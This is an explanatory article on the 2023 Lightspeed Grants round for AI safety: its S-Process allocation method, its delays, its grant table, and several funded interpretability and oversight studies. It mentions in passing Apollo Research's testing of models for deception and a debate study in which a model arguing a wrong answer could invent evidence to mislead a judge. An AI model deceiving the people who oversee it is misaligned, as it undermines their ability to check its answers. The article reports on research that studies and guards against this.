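# The Lightspeed Grants 2023 round: who was funded and for what

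## What was the Lightspeed Grants round, and how did it decide whom to fund?

Lightspeed Grants was a grant programme that ran one round, in the summer of 2023, and mostly funded work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Its organiser was Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs the discussion site LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, California. Most of the money came from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype and later became a major donor to AI safety. Tallinn was already giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme whose software Lightcone had helped to write. Lightcone's chief executive, Oliver Habryka, described Lightspeed as a kind of spinoff of SFF and wanted Tallinn and other donors to have competing ways of distributing their money.

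### The terms of the launch

On 7 June 2023, Habryka (2023) announced a $5 million budget in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* and invited requests for between $5,000 and the full $5 million. The form was expected to take one to two hours. Applicants who needed a quick answer could opt for one within 14 days, and everyone else would hear within 30 to 60 days, around the start of August.

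Habryka had by then judged grants for more than five years, for SFF and for the Long-Term Future Fund, another funder of AI safety work, and he thought the process served both applicants and donors badly. Applicants filled in needlessly complicated forms and waited months, often without news. Donors played what he called "donor-chicken", each holding back to see whether somebody else would pay first. The delays hurt small experiments most, because a person with an idea might wait months for money to try it and then months more for money to continue. He also expected that year's surge of public interest in AI risk to produce new donors, who would want to see applications themselves rather than simply give their money to a fund.

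Individuals, nonprofits and projects with no charitable status could all apply. Hack Club Bank would receive the money for projects that needed a registered charity to do so. One commenter doubted the two-hour estimate because individuals had to budget for their own payroll and self-employment taxes, and Habryka advised applying anyway. The form seems to have been short. Austin Chen, a co-founder of the forecasting site Manifold Markets, made his application public. His *Manifund Regranting Program* makes the case for $500,000 with a link, a few short paragraphs and a three-line budget.

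The launch post listed four areas where projects seemed most likely to change humanity's long-run course: reducing the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI (one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects), preventing the creation or spread of new pathogens, improving the reasoning of important decision-makers, and finding "crucial considerations" that could alter how people understand the future. Projects outside these areas were also welcome. Habryka gave seven earlier grants from SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund as examples of what he wanted.

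| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Filan | $23,544 | Twelve more episodes of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research |
| SERI MATS | $316,000 | An eight-week programme pairing new alignment researchers with mentors |
| Alignment Research Center | $72,000 | A retreat for winners of its contest on drawing out what an AI model knows |
| Robert Miles | $82,000 | A year's salary for videos and podcasts on AI safety, and for building a community |
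| Manifold Markets | $200,000 | Four months' salary for three people building a play-money prediction market |
| Fund for Alignment Research | $524,000 | Research on the robustness and interpretability of AI models, and on learning human preferences |
| RADVAC | $13,000 | Support for scientists developing a self-administered COVID vaccine |

Five of the seven grants concern AI, and they account for about 83% of the $1.23 million. Four of those five paid for training, a retreat or communication, with no research programme. An applicant who studied the list would therefore have concluded that Lightspeed cared most about AI and was willing to pay for people to enter the field.

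Lightspeed received about 600 requests. The default amounts applicants asked for totaled roughly $150 million, and the most they said they could use totaled roughly $350 million. Habryka estimated that $15–20 million of this met the bar he had applied at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund, and that with more time he might have found another $5–10 million. He expected to distribute $5–10 million, and by his later account Lightspeed distributed around $10 million, about 7% of the default requests by value. Many applicants whom Habryka would have funded must therefore have gone without funding. Lightspeed's recommendations appear in the table SFF published for the second half of 2023.

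### The evaluators and the S-Process

Five evaluators judged the applications, each for a $20,000 honorarium. According to Habryka, Lightcone and the funders chose them for their general reasoning ability and for personal networks that included applicants and their references. An evaluator who knows an applicant has better information but also more reason to be kind. Lightcone appears never to have published the five names, so outsiders cannot check how this worked in practice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is more open about its evaluators. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of that year's twelve and states that the other three preferred anonymity. Habryka disclosed only that none of Lightspeed's five served in the SFF rounds immediately before and after. He also wrote of evaluating the applications himself, so he may have been one of the five.

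Lightspeed allocated funding through the S-Process, the method that SFF already used. The evaluators did not vote, and nobody averaged their scores.

1. Each evaluator draws a curve for every project they rate, showing how much good an extra dollar would do at each level of funding (economists call this a marginal utility function). Taken together, an evaluator's curves fix the order in which that person would spend money.
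2. Each funder decides how much money each evaluator should distribute.
3. The software works out what each evaluator would fund with that budget if nobody else were taking part.
4. Wherever several evaluators have paid for the same dollar of a project's funding, the software refunds the excess to them in equal shares.
5. Each evaluator's refund goes to the next items on that person's own list, again without regard to what the others are doing.
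6. The software repeats the last three steps until the refunds shrink to almost nothing.

The launch post illustrates the refund with four evaluators who each give $1,000 to the same organisation. The organisation gets $1,000, not $4,000, and each evaluator gets $750 back and bears $250. More generally, when *n* evaluators overlap on a sum, each gets back (*n* − 1)/*n* of it.

The steps have to repeat because redirected refunds can create new overlaps, as an invented example shows. Suppose Ann and Ben have $100,000 each. Ann would give $60,000 to project X and $40,000 to project Y, while Ben would give everything to X. They overlap on the first $60,000 of X, so each gets $30,000 back. Ann's refund goes to her next choice, project Z. Ben's goes to his next choice, Y, where it overlaps with the first $30,000 that Ann gave, so each gets $15,000 back. The total refund has fallen from $60,000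 to $30,000, and the software repeats the steps.

Under this design, a project needed only one evaluator who ranked it highly and had the budget for it, and nothing in the published steps gave the other evaluators a veto. The funders kept control, since they could read the evaluators' reasoning, change the amounts at the end or withdraw altogether. Each supporter of a popular project had to spend less on it, which left more for favourites that nobody else shared. Such a process would probably produce a varied list of grants, including some that most of the evaluators would not have chosen. Habryka wrote that the method rested on "somewhat dubious but probably not too terrible assumptions". Lightcone had settled on it after trying many variations.

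The refund also reduces donor-chicken but doesn't fully eliminate it. In the example of the four evaluators, an honest supporter pays $250. If one of them kept quiet, the other three would cover the $1,000 at about $333 each, and the quiet one would have $250 more for other things. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has been an SFF evaluator four times, judged that people can game the S-Process somewhat, but not without making it obvious, and that honest play works well enough. Writing as thezvi in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he was more worried about workload. In SFF's 2026 round, the evaluators faced over 200 applications even after a first filter, and he found it impossible to keep that many in his head. Lightspeed had five people to handle about 600 requests.

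### Venture grants

Lightspeed could not answer applicants within 14 days if it waited for every evaluator's curves, so it added a faster process. Applicants who ticked a box and explained why they needed a quick decision became eligible for a venture grant, which one authorised person could make immediately without consulting the others. These grants would be assessed later in the full round, and Lightcone would raise or lower each grantor's budget according to how much good their grants seemed to have done.

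Lightcone had planned to recruit its own venture grantors but found it quicker to use those of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF already ran a similar programme of speculation grants, and for this round its members could spend their existing balances on Lightspeed applicants. As a result, the two programmes' accounts overlapped. When Lightspeed recommended money that a speculation grant had already covered, SFF credited the recommendation to Lightspeed and the payment to the body that had made the earlier grant.

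### Was it fast?

People immediately questioned the promised speed. A member of the LessWrong team thought "lightspeed" should mean about 24 hours and proposed the name "Quite Fast Grants". A would-be applicant complained that organisations in effective altruism, the charitable movement that provides much AI safety funding, routinely broke their promises about reply times, and asked why Lightspeed would be different. Habryka called the criticism fair, but he was confident about the early August date because the evaluation schedule depended on it. He also expected to answer the urgent requests within 14 days, though possibly by rejecting many of them.

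The expected decision date soon slipped from early August to mid-August. Chen's July form already included a question about whether he needed a response "faster than mid-August". On 29 July Lightcone wrote to the more than 200 people who had asked for a venture grant as well as a full evaluation. It told them that venture granting was over, and that decisions would probably come on 14 August and money by the end of the month. A decision on 14 August would mean a wait of 39 days for someone who applied on the last day and 68 days for someone who applied on the first, which is past the promised limit of 60.

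Months later, an applicant who had proposed testing wastewater for disease in Nigeria wrote that he had still heard nothing. Habryka found that Lightcone had emailed the applicant on 8 August, but the message had bounced. The date suggests that at least some answers went out only days after the original target.

In a later forum discussion, one commenter argued that Lightspeed had taken much longer than expected and that nobody should name a programme after something its competitors fail at. The commenter also found the S-Process a strange choice for a quick programme, since one missing input can hold up the whole calculation, but thought Lightcone had communicated well, far better than the Long-Term Future Fund, and wanted another round. Habryka replied that the commenter had overlooked speculation grants, the fastest grant mechanism he knew of. He recalled that Lightcone had told everyone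 within two weeks whether they would get one, and had announced the main decisions at the deadline or perhaps a week or two after it. He said more money had then come in and Lightcone had reversed some of its rejections.

The dates support Habryka's account of the main round, which ran about two weeks late but took far less time than the months he had complained of elsewhere. His memory of the venture grants is harder to reconcile with the message of 29 July. By then even the last people to apply had waited 23 days, and Lightcone was telling over 200 applicants, about a third of the total if each had made one request, that the fast route had closed. They may also have received an earlier answer. If not, many of the people who relied on the 14-day promise did not get an answer in time.

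### Why there was no second round

The launch post mentioned future rounds, probably with larger budgets. None followed, which Habryka said was because the programme could not raise enough money to cover its own running costs. The evaluators were paid $100,000. The round also took about eight months of Lightcone staff time, much of it Habryka's. He took no salary but valued his time at around $700,000 a year to the organisation. He estimated that continuing the programme would cost about $500,000 a year. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field, had told Lightcone that it would pay only for the work on LessWrong, and soon afterwards it stopped paying for that too. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had gone bankrupt in November 2022, was also suing Lightcone, and Habryka said it was difficult to combine a lawsuit with distributing millions of dollars. He remained interested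 in reviving the programme but doubted that Lightcone could sustain it.

In July 2026 Habryka launched a successor to Lightspeed that charges fees. His *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes a platform built on the software behind SFF and Lightspeed, with a funding round planned every three months. Donors pay 3% to the platform and 2% to the evaluators, with discounts for the largest donors. On a round of $20 million, the 3% would bring in up to $600,000, more than Lightspeed had needed for a year. The S-Process has changed slightly: donors who want to fund the same project now split its cost in proportion to their budgets rather than equally. Lightcone also named its evaluators this time, including Mowshowitz, Habryka himself and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, including $10 million from Tallinn on condition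 that other donors matched it and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune had funded Open Philanthropy. Applications closed on 23 August, and recommendations were due around 23 October. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* announced that the first round's grants were decided and offered a report on what it had funded.

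## Who received how much, and what does the published table leave out?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF, 2023) published the only list of Lightspeed's grants, which it included in its own announcement at Tallinn's request. Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million in grants, slightly more than the $9.16 million from SFF's own process.

Lightcone had meant to publish its own announcement. When someone compiling a document on who had funded what in AI safety couldn't find a list of the grants, Habryka replied that Lightcone should have published a separate table, but that this had seemed a lower priority once SFF's page included them. He added that a retrospective might come out soon. Neither seems to have appeared. By November 2026 the website of Lightcone Commons, the successor platform, linked to a report on the new platform's first round. It mentioned Lightspeed only as one of the programmes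 behind a combined total of more than $100 million.

### How to read the table

Each row of the published table has a label, four amounts, a receiving charity and a purpose. The first amount column, headed "Jaan Tallinn via LSG", shows Lightspeed's money. The other three show money from the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies), from Tallinn through SFF, and from Tallinn through a related body called Survival and Flourishing .Com. Of the 118 rows, 95 show money from Lightspeed, and 82 of those show no money in the other three columns. The row for Lightcone, which ran Lightspeed, shows $0 from Lightspeed and $410,000 from SFF.

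Lightspeed decided its grant amounts first, and SFF then took them into account so that the two rounds would not overfund the same applicant. If a project received a large Lightspeed grant and a small SFF one, that may therefore mean only that it already had enough funding.

The symbols after the amounts work as follows:

- **‡** follows the bracketed tranche 1 amount. The figure to its left is Lightspeed's total, so subtracting one from the other gives tranche 2.
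- **†** follows a speculation grant. If it exceeded SFF's recommendation, SFF meant to pay only the speculation grant. If it was smaller, it counted towards the recommendation.
- **¶** marks four entries where the speculation grant also covered Lightspeed's tranche 2.
- **§** concerns a single grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which received nothing from Lightspeed.
- **\*** would mark a grant that an evaluator wished to disown publicly. No grant has one, though it is unclear whether Lightspeed's evaluators had that option.

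The page also uses † and ‡ in its notes on the totals for each funding source, where they have different meanings.

### The largest and smallest grants

The 95 Lightspeed amounts add up to $9,623,415, which matches the announced $9.62 million. The table therefore probably includes every Lightspeed grant, even though SFF described it as showing only "most" of the final recommendations. Neither SFF nor Lightcone published further statistics, so the figures below come from adding up the rows.

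The entries range from $1,000 to $493,000. The median is $54,900 and the mean is about $101,000, because a few large grants raise the average. The ten largest entries account for 37% of the money, all 29 entries of $100,000 or more for 73%, and the 47 entries below the median for 11%.

| Entry | Field | Tranche 1 | Tranche 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | AI safety research | $438,000 | $55,000 | $493,000 |
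| FAR AI | AI safety research | $411,600 | $60,977 | $472,577 |
| Schnabel AI Safety Litigation | AI law | $220,200 | $184,000 | $404,200 |
| Palisade Research | AI safety research | $195,500 | $206,127 | $401,627 |
| Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) | AI safety research | $316,900 | $23,000 | $339,900 |
| Campos Safer AI Project | AI policy | $144,800 | $181,000 | $325,800 |
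| Legal Priorities Project | AI law | $199,900 | $103,000 | $302,900 |
| SERI MATS | AI safety training | $0 | $297,818 | $297,818 |
| MATS London | AI safety training | $185,300 | $97,000 | $282,300 |
| Apollo Research | AI safety research | $239,500 | $37,669 | $277,169 |

Some recipients have more than one entry in the table, so ranking the entries understates how much they received. SERI MATS and MATS London are two arms of one training programme, and their combined $580,118 would rank first. Three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism movement, have separate entries that total $405,000. According to the receiving-charity column, six entries totalling $690,659, including those three, went through the charities of the Effective Ventures group, which gave various effective altruism projects a legal home.

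Five entries are below $5,000, the smallest request Lightspeed invited. Those applicants probably received only part of what they asked for, which the S-Process allows.

### Why there are two tranches

Tranche 1 comes to $5,669,156, a little over the $5 million budget that Habryka announced in June. Tranche 2 adds $3,954,259, raising the total by 70%. SFF's page gives no date or reason for the split.

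Habryka gave a likely reason in a later forum discussion, *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, where he said late money had reversed some rejections. The table is consistent with his account. It lists 27 entries with $0 in tranche 1, whose combined $1.92 million all came from tranche 2. They include Carey AI Safety Research at $191,000, Raffel Alignment Methods Review at $111,000 and the three Centre for Effective Altruism teams. The table doesn't show whether all 27 had been rejected, and some may still have been waiting for an answer.

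The other half of tranche 2 went to 51 entries that already had grants from tranche 1. Some increases were large relative to the original grant. Epistea, a Czech nonprofit, went from $40,000 to $229,000, and Palisade Research's total more than doubled. Eight other increases were exactly $1,000, on grants as small as $1,200. The other 17 tranche 1 entries received nothing more, including the Campaign for Responsible AI, which had received $250,000.

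### Why the listed amount can mislead

Orthogonal has the largest Lightspeed total in the table, $493,000, but Lightspeed was not due to pay all of it. The total consists of $438,000 in tranche 1 and $55,000 in tranche 2. The SFF column lists a recommendation of $0 and a speculation grant of $275,000. Under the ¶ rule, the speculation grant had already covered the $55,000, so tranche 2 added no money. The funders therefore intended Orthogonal to receive $438,000 plus $275,000, or $713,000. That is $220,000 more than the Lightspeed column shows and $55,000 less than the sum of the two columns.

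In the three other ¶ entries, the speculation grant covered everything Lightspeed had recommended:

- SERI MATS, with $297,818 from Lightspeed and an $885,000 speculation grant
- Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford, with $76,000 and $275,000
- the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, with $22,125 and $600,000

Across the four entries, speculation grants covered $450,943 of Lightspeed's recommendations, leaving $9,172,472 for Lightspeed itself to pay. Subtracting those grants also moves FAR AI ahead of Orthogonal and drops SERI MATS out of the top ten.

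### Which causes received the money

The grants have no official classification, but their labels are enough for a rough estimate. The table below puts each entry in one group, based on the subject named in its label or, where the label is just an organisation's name, on that organisation's main work. Entries whose labels give too little information, such as Freestyle Research and Vinelight, are in a separate group.

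| Group | Entries | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | 31 | $4,000,727 | 42% |
| AI policy, law and advocacy | 12 | $1,570,281 | 16% |
| Community organisations and bodies working on several risks | 12 | $1,424,659 | 15% |
| AI field-building (training, events, advice and communication) | 17 | $1,228,218 | 13% |
| Other subjects | 10 | $419,330 | 4% |
| Unclear | 13 | $980,200 | 10% |

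By this count, about 71% of the money was for work on AI. The true share is probably higher, because some of the unclear projects may concern AI and the organisations that cover several risks do much of their work on it. One of these organisations, the Long-Term Future Fund, makes grants itself, so the table does not show the final recipients of its $197,659.

The figure for research is less certain. ALTER's $339,900 could reasonably belong with the organizations that work on several risks, which would reduce research to 38%. The Campos project could count as research rather than policy. Four of the unclear labels also sound like AI research: Hebbar Cognition Theory, Haddad Automating Experts, Dupuis Cyborg Cognition and Bloom's Trajectory Models Study. Counting these four and the Campos project as research, while keeping ALTER there, would raise the figure to 51%.

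Even by the lowest of these estimates, research received about three times as much as field-building. The examples in Habryka's launch post had suggested a more even balance. The post also named preventing new pathogens as a priority, but little of the money clearly went to that. The clearest example is SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA and received $32,930 from Lightspeed, compared with $803,000 from SFF. Campaigns to halt AI development also received little. The three entries whose labels mention a pause or moratorium total $138,900, or 1.4%.

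### What the table leaves out

The column heading attributes all the Lightspeed money to Tallinn, but on the same page the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes him only as the round's largest funder. At the launch, Habryka had called him the "primary funder" and invited others to join. If any did, the table omits their names and shares, so it doesn't show whose money paid for tranche 2. Lightcone was more open in 2026, when *Lightcone Commons* named most of the expected funders of its first round, down to one giving about $100,000.

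The table also doesn't show whether anyone received the money, since it records only what the funders intended to give. Lightcone's figures for what Lightspeed distributed do not agree. Habryka put the total at around $10 million in the forum discussion, but his fundraising appeal on the donation site Manifund, *Lightcone Infrastructure*, puts it at about $8 million. The table's $9.62 million falls between the two, as does the $9.17 million left after subtracting the subsumed amounts. Loose rounding or grants that fell through could explain the gap.

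The table also omits the unsuccessful applications and the amounts that successful applicants requested. If each entry corresponds to one request, Lightspeed funded roughly one request in six, but a much smaller share of the money requested. The average request was about $250,000 and the average grant about $101,000, so Lightspeed must have favoured smaller requests or given many applicants less than they asked for, but the table doesn't show which.

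The table also shows little about the fast route. Only six Lightspeed entries list a speculation grant, and all six are for organisations. Either no individual in the table received one, or SFF recorded those grants elsewhere. The table therefore cannot show how well Lightspeed kept its promise of an answer within 14 days.

The most serious gap is that none of the 95 entries has a specific purpose beyond what its label suggests. In 68 of them, worth $4,679,556 or 49% of the money, both the receiving charity and the purpose are still listed as "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement". These include two of the ten largest, the Schnabel and Campos projects. The other 27 name a charity or have "N/A" in its place, and their purpose is always "General Support".

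The labels are often unclear. About 50 of them appear to be a surname and a few words on the topic, with no first name, institution or link. "Acs Base Rate Forecast" could refer to a person called Acs or to the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which is also abbreviated ACS and has its own row. "Short Women in AI Safety" presumably refers to a project for women in the field run by someone named Short.

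## What did the AI safety research grants pay for?

Most of the research money went to organisations, which could spend it as they liked. Of the $4.0 million counted above as research, $2.25 million went to seven organisations, $16,154 to the Center for AI Safety, and the remaining $1.74 million to 23 smaller projects, mostly by individuals.

At least three individual recipients have publicly credited Lightspeed: Adam Shai, Joseph Bloom and Noa Nabeshima. All three worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. Their grants total $216,400, about 5% of the research money. They probably did better than the average recipient, since people whose projects fail seldom publish a paper in which to thank a funder.

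### The research organisations

The table compares Lightspeed's funding for the seven organisations with what they were due from the other columns of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list. Orthogonal's figure excludes the $55,000 that a speculation grant had already covered.

| Organisation | Main work | Lightspeed | Other columns | Lightspeed's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | Robustness and interpretability of AI models | $472,577 | $404,000 | 54% |
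| Orthogonal | Mathematical theory of how to give an AI a goal | $438,000 | $275,000 | 61% |
| Palisade Research | Dangerous AI capabilities, such as hacking | $401,627 | $164,000 | 71% |
| ALTER | Large-scale risks, including AI, from a base in Israel | $339,900 | $0 | 100% |
| Apollo Research | Testing AI models for deception | $277,169 | $605,331 | 31% |
| Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) | How humans and AI systems interact | $231,500 | $12,000 | 95% |
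| Timaeus | How structure forms in a model during training | $29,400 | $426,000 | 6% |

Orthogonal and Apollo launched in the spring of 2023 and Timaeus launched that October, so their grants were close to start-up funding.

All seven grants were for general support, which organisations pool with the rest of their budget, so it is hard to credit Lightspeed with any particular result. Funding in the table's other columns made up 46% of the combined $4.1 million, and that excludes any donors not in the table.

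SFF also adjusted its amounts to Lightspeed's, so a smaller Lightspeed grant might have led to a larger SFF one. Timaeus would probably have done about as well without its $29,400. Lightspeed's money is more likely to have mattered to ALTER and ACS, which received little or nothing from the funders in the other columns.

FAR AI has since started its own grant programme, which Lightspeed did not fund. According to FAR AI's *Grantmaking* page, the programme supports academics and independent researchers with $12 million from Open Philanthropy, and considers only people whom experts have nominated. One grant went to Nicholas Tomlin at the University of California, Berkeley, for work on explaining the decisions of AI systems that play chess and Go better than any human. Around the time of the Lightspeed round, FAR AI had also administered a $40,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to Lisa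 Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid, who were preparing academic papers on a way to steer a language model by adding to its internal activity.

### Bloom and Nabeshima: breaking a model's activity into concepts

Bloom and Nabeshima both worked on sparse autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to rebuild another model's internal activity from a large dictionary of "features". A penalty during training keeps the number of active features low. Ideally each feature then stands for something a person can recognise, such as the names of presidents.

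Other funders had paid for some of the early work. In a report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe two years of support for Logan Smith, at $40,000 every six months, and further support for his collaborator Hoagy Cunningham. Smith and Cunningham's team used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable directions in language models. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, thought that this work and the AI company Anthropic's work on the same method were among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who read a draft objected that Anthropic's work was much more valuable, because only Anthropic had given other researchers enough evidence to build on.

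The table lists Bloom's $52,000 grant as "Bloom's Trajectory Models Study". Trajectory models learn from records of what an agent saw, did and achieved, and predict what it will do next. In a progress report to Manifund, which also funded him, Bloom wrote that he had studied these models for part of a four-month period and then switched to sparse autoencoders. He had published a post showing how to manipulate the representation of a goal inside one such model, and had co-written another on changing how a language model spells. He added that the work had gone more slowly than he expected and might be partly redundant.

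Soon after the switch, Bloom (2024) publicly released 12 autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied language model, in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Each has about 25,000 features. To test them, he replaced the model's activity at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. The model's loss, a measure of error, was 3.3 normally and between 3.3 and 3.6 with the replacements, so the autoencoders had kept most of the information needed to predict text.

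Bloom also reported that training took 3 hours, down from 20 for a larger autoencoder the week before. Part of the reduction came from using half as many features and less than a third of the text. The day after he published, someone found a mistake in his code for reviving dead features, which are features that never become active. Bloom investigated and concluded that the autoencoders were still quite good, but that he had overestimated how much the technique had helped, because an autoencoder with fewer features has fewer dead ones anyway.

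Bloom credited Lightspeed, Manifund's regranting programme and other donors, and did the work while at MATS, which Lightspeed also supported. The autoencoders are still available in 2026 on Neuronpedia, a site for browsing features. According to his forum profile, Bloom later co-founded Decode Research, which builds tools for AI safety researchers, and then joined an interpretability team concerned with deceptive AI. ML Anthology's *Bloom, Joseph Isaac* lists eight publications, the latest from 2026. There is no sign that Lightspeed paid for this later work.

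One of those eight papers, *A Is for Absorption*, identified a fault in sparse autoencoders that Nabeshima then tried to fix. Nabeshima's grant was $88,900, and the resulting write-up, from late 2024, says Lightspeed's funding made the research possible.

The fault appears in larger autoencoders. In a small one, Nabeshima found a feature that responded to female names and to words such as "she" and "girl". In a larger one, "Lily" and "Sue" had their own features, and the general feature often failed to respond to those two names. Training penalizes active features, and since "Lily" always implies a female name, the autoencoder can use one fewer by letting the "Lily" feature carry both meanings. In still larger autoencoders, separate features for many names replaced the general one. A researcher looking at such an autoencoder could wrongly conclude that the model has no general concept of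 a female name.

Nabeshima's solution was the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. It orders the features and trains them in ten nested groups at once. The smallest group has to rebuild the model's activity without the other features, so a general feature must still respond to "Lily" because a more specific feature that covers it may be absent. Nabeshima then compared a Matryoshka autoencoder with an ordinary one, each with 25,000 features. The Matryoshka version had a feature that matched the small autoencoder's general one with a correlation of 0.98, while the closest match in the ordinary version responded only to forms of "she".

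Training a Matryoshka autoencoder takes 1.5 times as long as training an ordinary one, and it often rebuilds the model's activity only about as well as an ordinary one 0.4 times its size. Nabeshima had tested the method only on a four-layer model that writes very simple stories.

Better evidence came within a week, when a second team published *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*. The team had independently come up with the same idea and the same name. It found far less absorption and more precise removal of chosen concepts, but mixed results on two other standard measures. The two efforts then merged, and Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) presented the method at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Martin-Linares and Ling have since built on the method in *Iterative Distillation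 for Feature-Consistent Sparse Autoencoders*. They use Matryoshka training to address the remaining problem that the features an autoencoder learns are often redundant and change from one training run to the next.

### Shai: predicting a shape inside a model

Shai's $75,500 grant led to Simplex, a new AI safety research organisation. In the forum post *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai wrote that the work began with Lightspeed money and continued at PIBBSS, a research programme for which SFF recommended $186,000 in the same table. The post also announced that Shai and Paul Riechers had received funding to start Simplex.

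The research is about what a language model keeps track of when it is trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose a hidden machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is either 0 or 1, and repeats. Someone who knows the pattern starts watching at an arbitrary moment and sees a 1. This is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as a random digit that came out as 1. If the next digit is also a 1, the observer knows exactly where the machine is in the pattern, because two 1s in a row can only be the fixed 1 followed by the random digit.

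In a paper with the same title as the post, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) call the observer's probabilities at any moment a belief state. Each new symbol *x* changes the belief state *η* to

*η′* = *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾ / (*ηT*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here *η* is a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state of the machine. The matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ gives the chance of moving from each state to each other state while printing *x*. **1** is a column of ones, so the bottom of the fraction is the sum of the entries on top. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

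Two different belief states can lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. An observer who has seen nothing gives even odds on the next digit. An observer who has just seen 0 and then 1 gives the same odds, but also knows that a 0 will come after the random digit. A model that stored only its next prediction would lose this information and make worse predictions later. The theory therefore implies that a good predictor should store the whole belief state.

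To test this, the team trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on text from a machine with three hidden states. The belief states for this machine form an intricate fractal when plotted inside a triangle. The team then used linear regression to look for the same arrangement in the 64 numbers that the network carries forward at its final layer, and found a close match. When the team shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the pattern collapsed to a single point, so the regression had not produced the fractal by itself.

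A second machine provided a stricter test because many of its 36 belief states lead to the same next-token prediction, so a network that stored only predictions would not need to keep those states apart. The team found that distances between the network's internal representations closely matched distances between belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions, with an R² of 0.31. The belief states appeared only when the team combined all the network's layers.

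This is good evidence about small networks. The machines had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, whereas modern language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. Nobody can calculate the correct belief states for ordinary language. The team showed that the belief states are present but did not test how the network updates them. The post described the connection to other AI safety work as an open question.

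Shai and colleagues presented the paper at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, in December 2024. By July 2025 Simplex had extended the theory to processes that an ordinary hidden-state machine would need infinitely many states to reproduce. Lightspeed funded the start of this work, before there was a result to show other funders.

### The other interpretability grants

Six more entries have labels that suggest interpretability, and they total $364,700:

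- Shard Theory Model Internals, $116,500
- Levoso Algorithm Interpretability, $86,000
- Farnik Interpretability, $60,000
- Carroll Developmental Interpretability, $50,900
- Jose Interpretability Research, $50,300
- Hiremath Interpretability Tools, $1,000

The Carroll entry is labelled with the same field that Timaeus works in. The Farnik entry may correspond to *Discovering latent goals (mechanistic interpretability PhD salary)*, a Manifund proposal to find out how language models represent goals. The proposal raised only $1,590 there and is marked "already fully funded elsewhere", which could refer to Lightspeed or another funder.

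### Khan: oversight by debate

The $20,000 entry "Khan AI Debate Oversight" shares a surname and a subject with a well-known paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The paper's acknowledgements list a British research council, the Effective Ventures Fund, University College London, MATS, Anthropic and FAR AI, among others, but not Lightspeed. Khan may have received the grant and spent it on something else, or left it out of the acknowledgements. Lightspeed also supported MATS and FAR AI, so its money could have reached the paper indirectly.

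The paper is about how people can check the answers of a system that knows more than they do, a problem that grows as AI improves. The team imitated this problem with questions about science fiction stories. Two copies of a language model that had read the story argued for different answers over three rounds, and a judge who had not read it then chose between them. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine.

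| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The percentages show how often the judge chose correctly, and guessing would give 50%. In the "one adviser" condition, a single model argued for an answer that was right half the time, and the judge could question it. The difference between the two methods grew as the team made the models more persuasive. Judges became less accurate with a single adviser but more accurate with debaters, because the models improved more at defending true answers than false ones.

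Khan and colleagues acknowledge limits to this result. Their debaters knew more than the judges but did not necessarily reason better, as a future system might. Training had also inclined the models towards honesty. Without the quotation tool, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could have invented a different story, and the judge would have had no way to notice.

### Alignment theory and the largest individual grants

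The three individual grants for theory totaled $635,600, almost three times as much as Shai, Bloom and Nabeshima received together. Hebbar Cognition Theory received $269,200, Payor Alignment Research $266,000 and Jha Agent Foundations Research $100,400. Agent foundations, which Orthogonal also works on, is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions.

Eight of the entries for individuals and small teams exceed $100,000 and are, or appear to be, for research. They are the three in theory, the shard theory project, Wang AI Safety Research ($244,500), Carey AI Safety Research ($191,000), Haddad Automating Experts ($186,700) and Raffel Alignment Methods Review ($111,000). The eight total about $1.49 million, nearly seven times the total of the three confirmed grants. Some may have led to important work, but with a label such as "AI Safety Research", an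 outsider has no stated aim to compare the results with.

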